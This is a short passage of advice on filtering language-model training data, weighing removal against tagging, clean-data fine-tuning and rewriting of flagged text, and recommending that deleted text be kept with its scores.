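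Removing text is better than tagging it when nobody should be able to extract the information from the model, particularly if others will have the weights. Removal is also reasonable when clean text is plentiful, since a developer who can train on only a tenth of the available pages loses little by skipping doubtful ones. The scorer needs high recall for removal, because each dangerous page it misses goes into training untagged.

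For a developer with an existing model and a small budget, further training on a very clean selection of text is a simpler first attempt than adding tokens. It also worked better for Gehman and colleagues, although they defined their token loosely. The selection should still cover the topics and dialects that the model has to handle. Rewriting flagged passages makes most sense when the model must respond well to hostile or unsafe openings and the developer can afford to run a capable model over those passages.

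The deleted text is worth storing along with its scores. The developer will need such examples to train a later detector or anti-expert, and if the scorer turns out to have mislabelled the text of a group of writers, the developer can restore it before the next training run.
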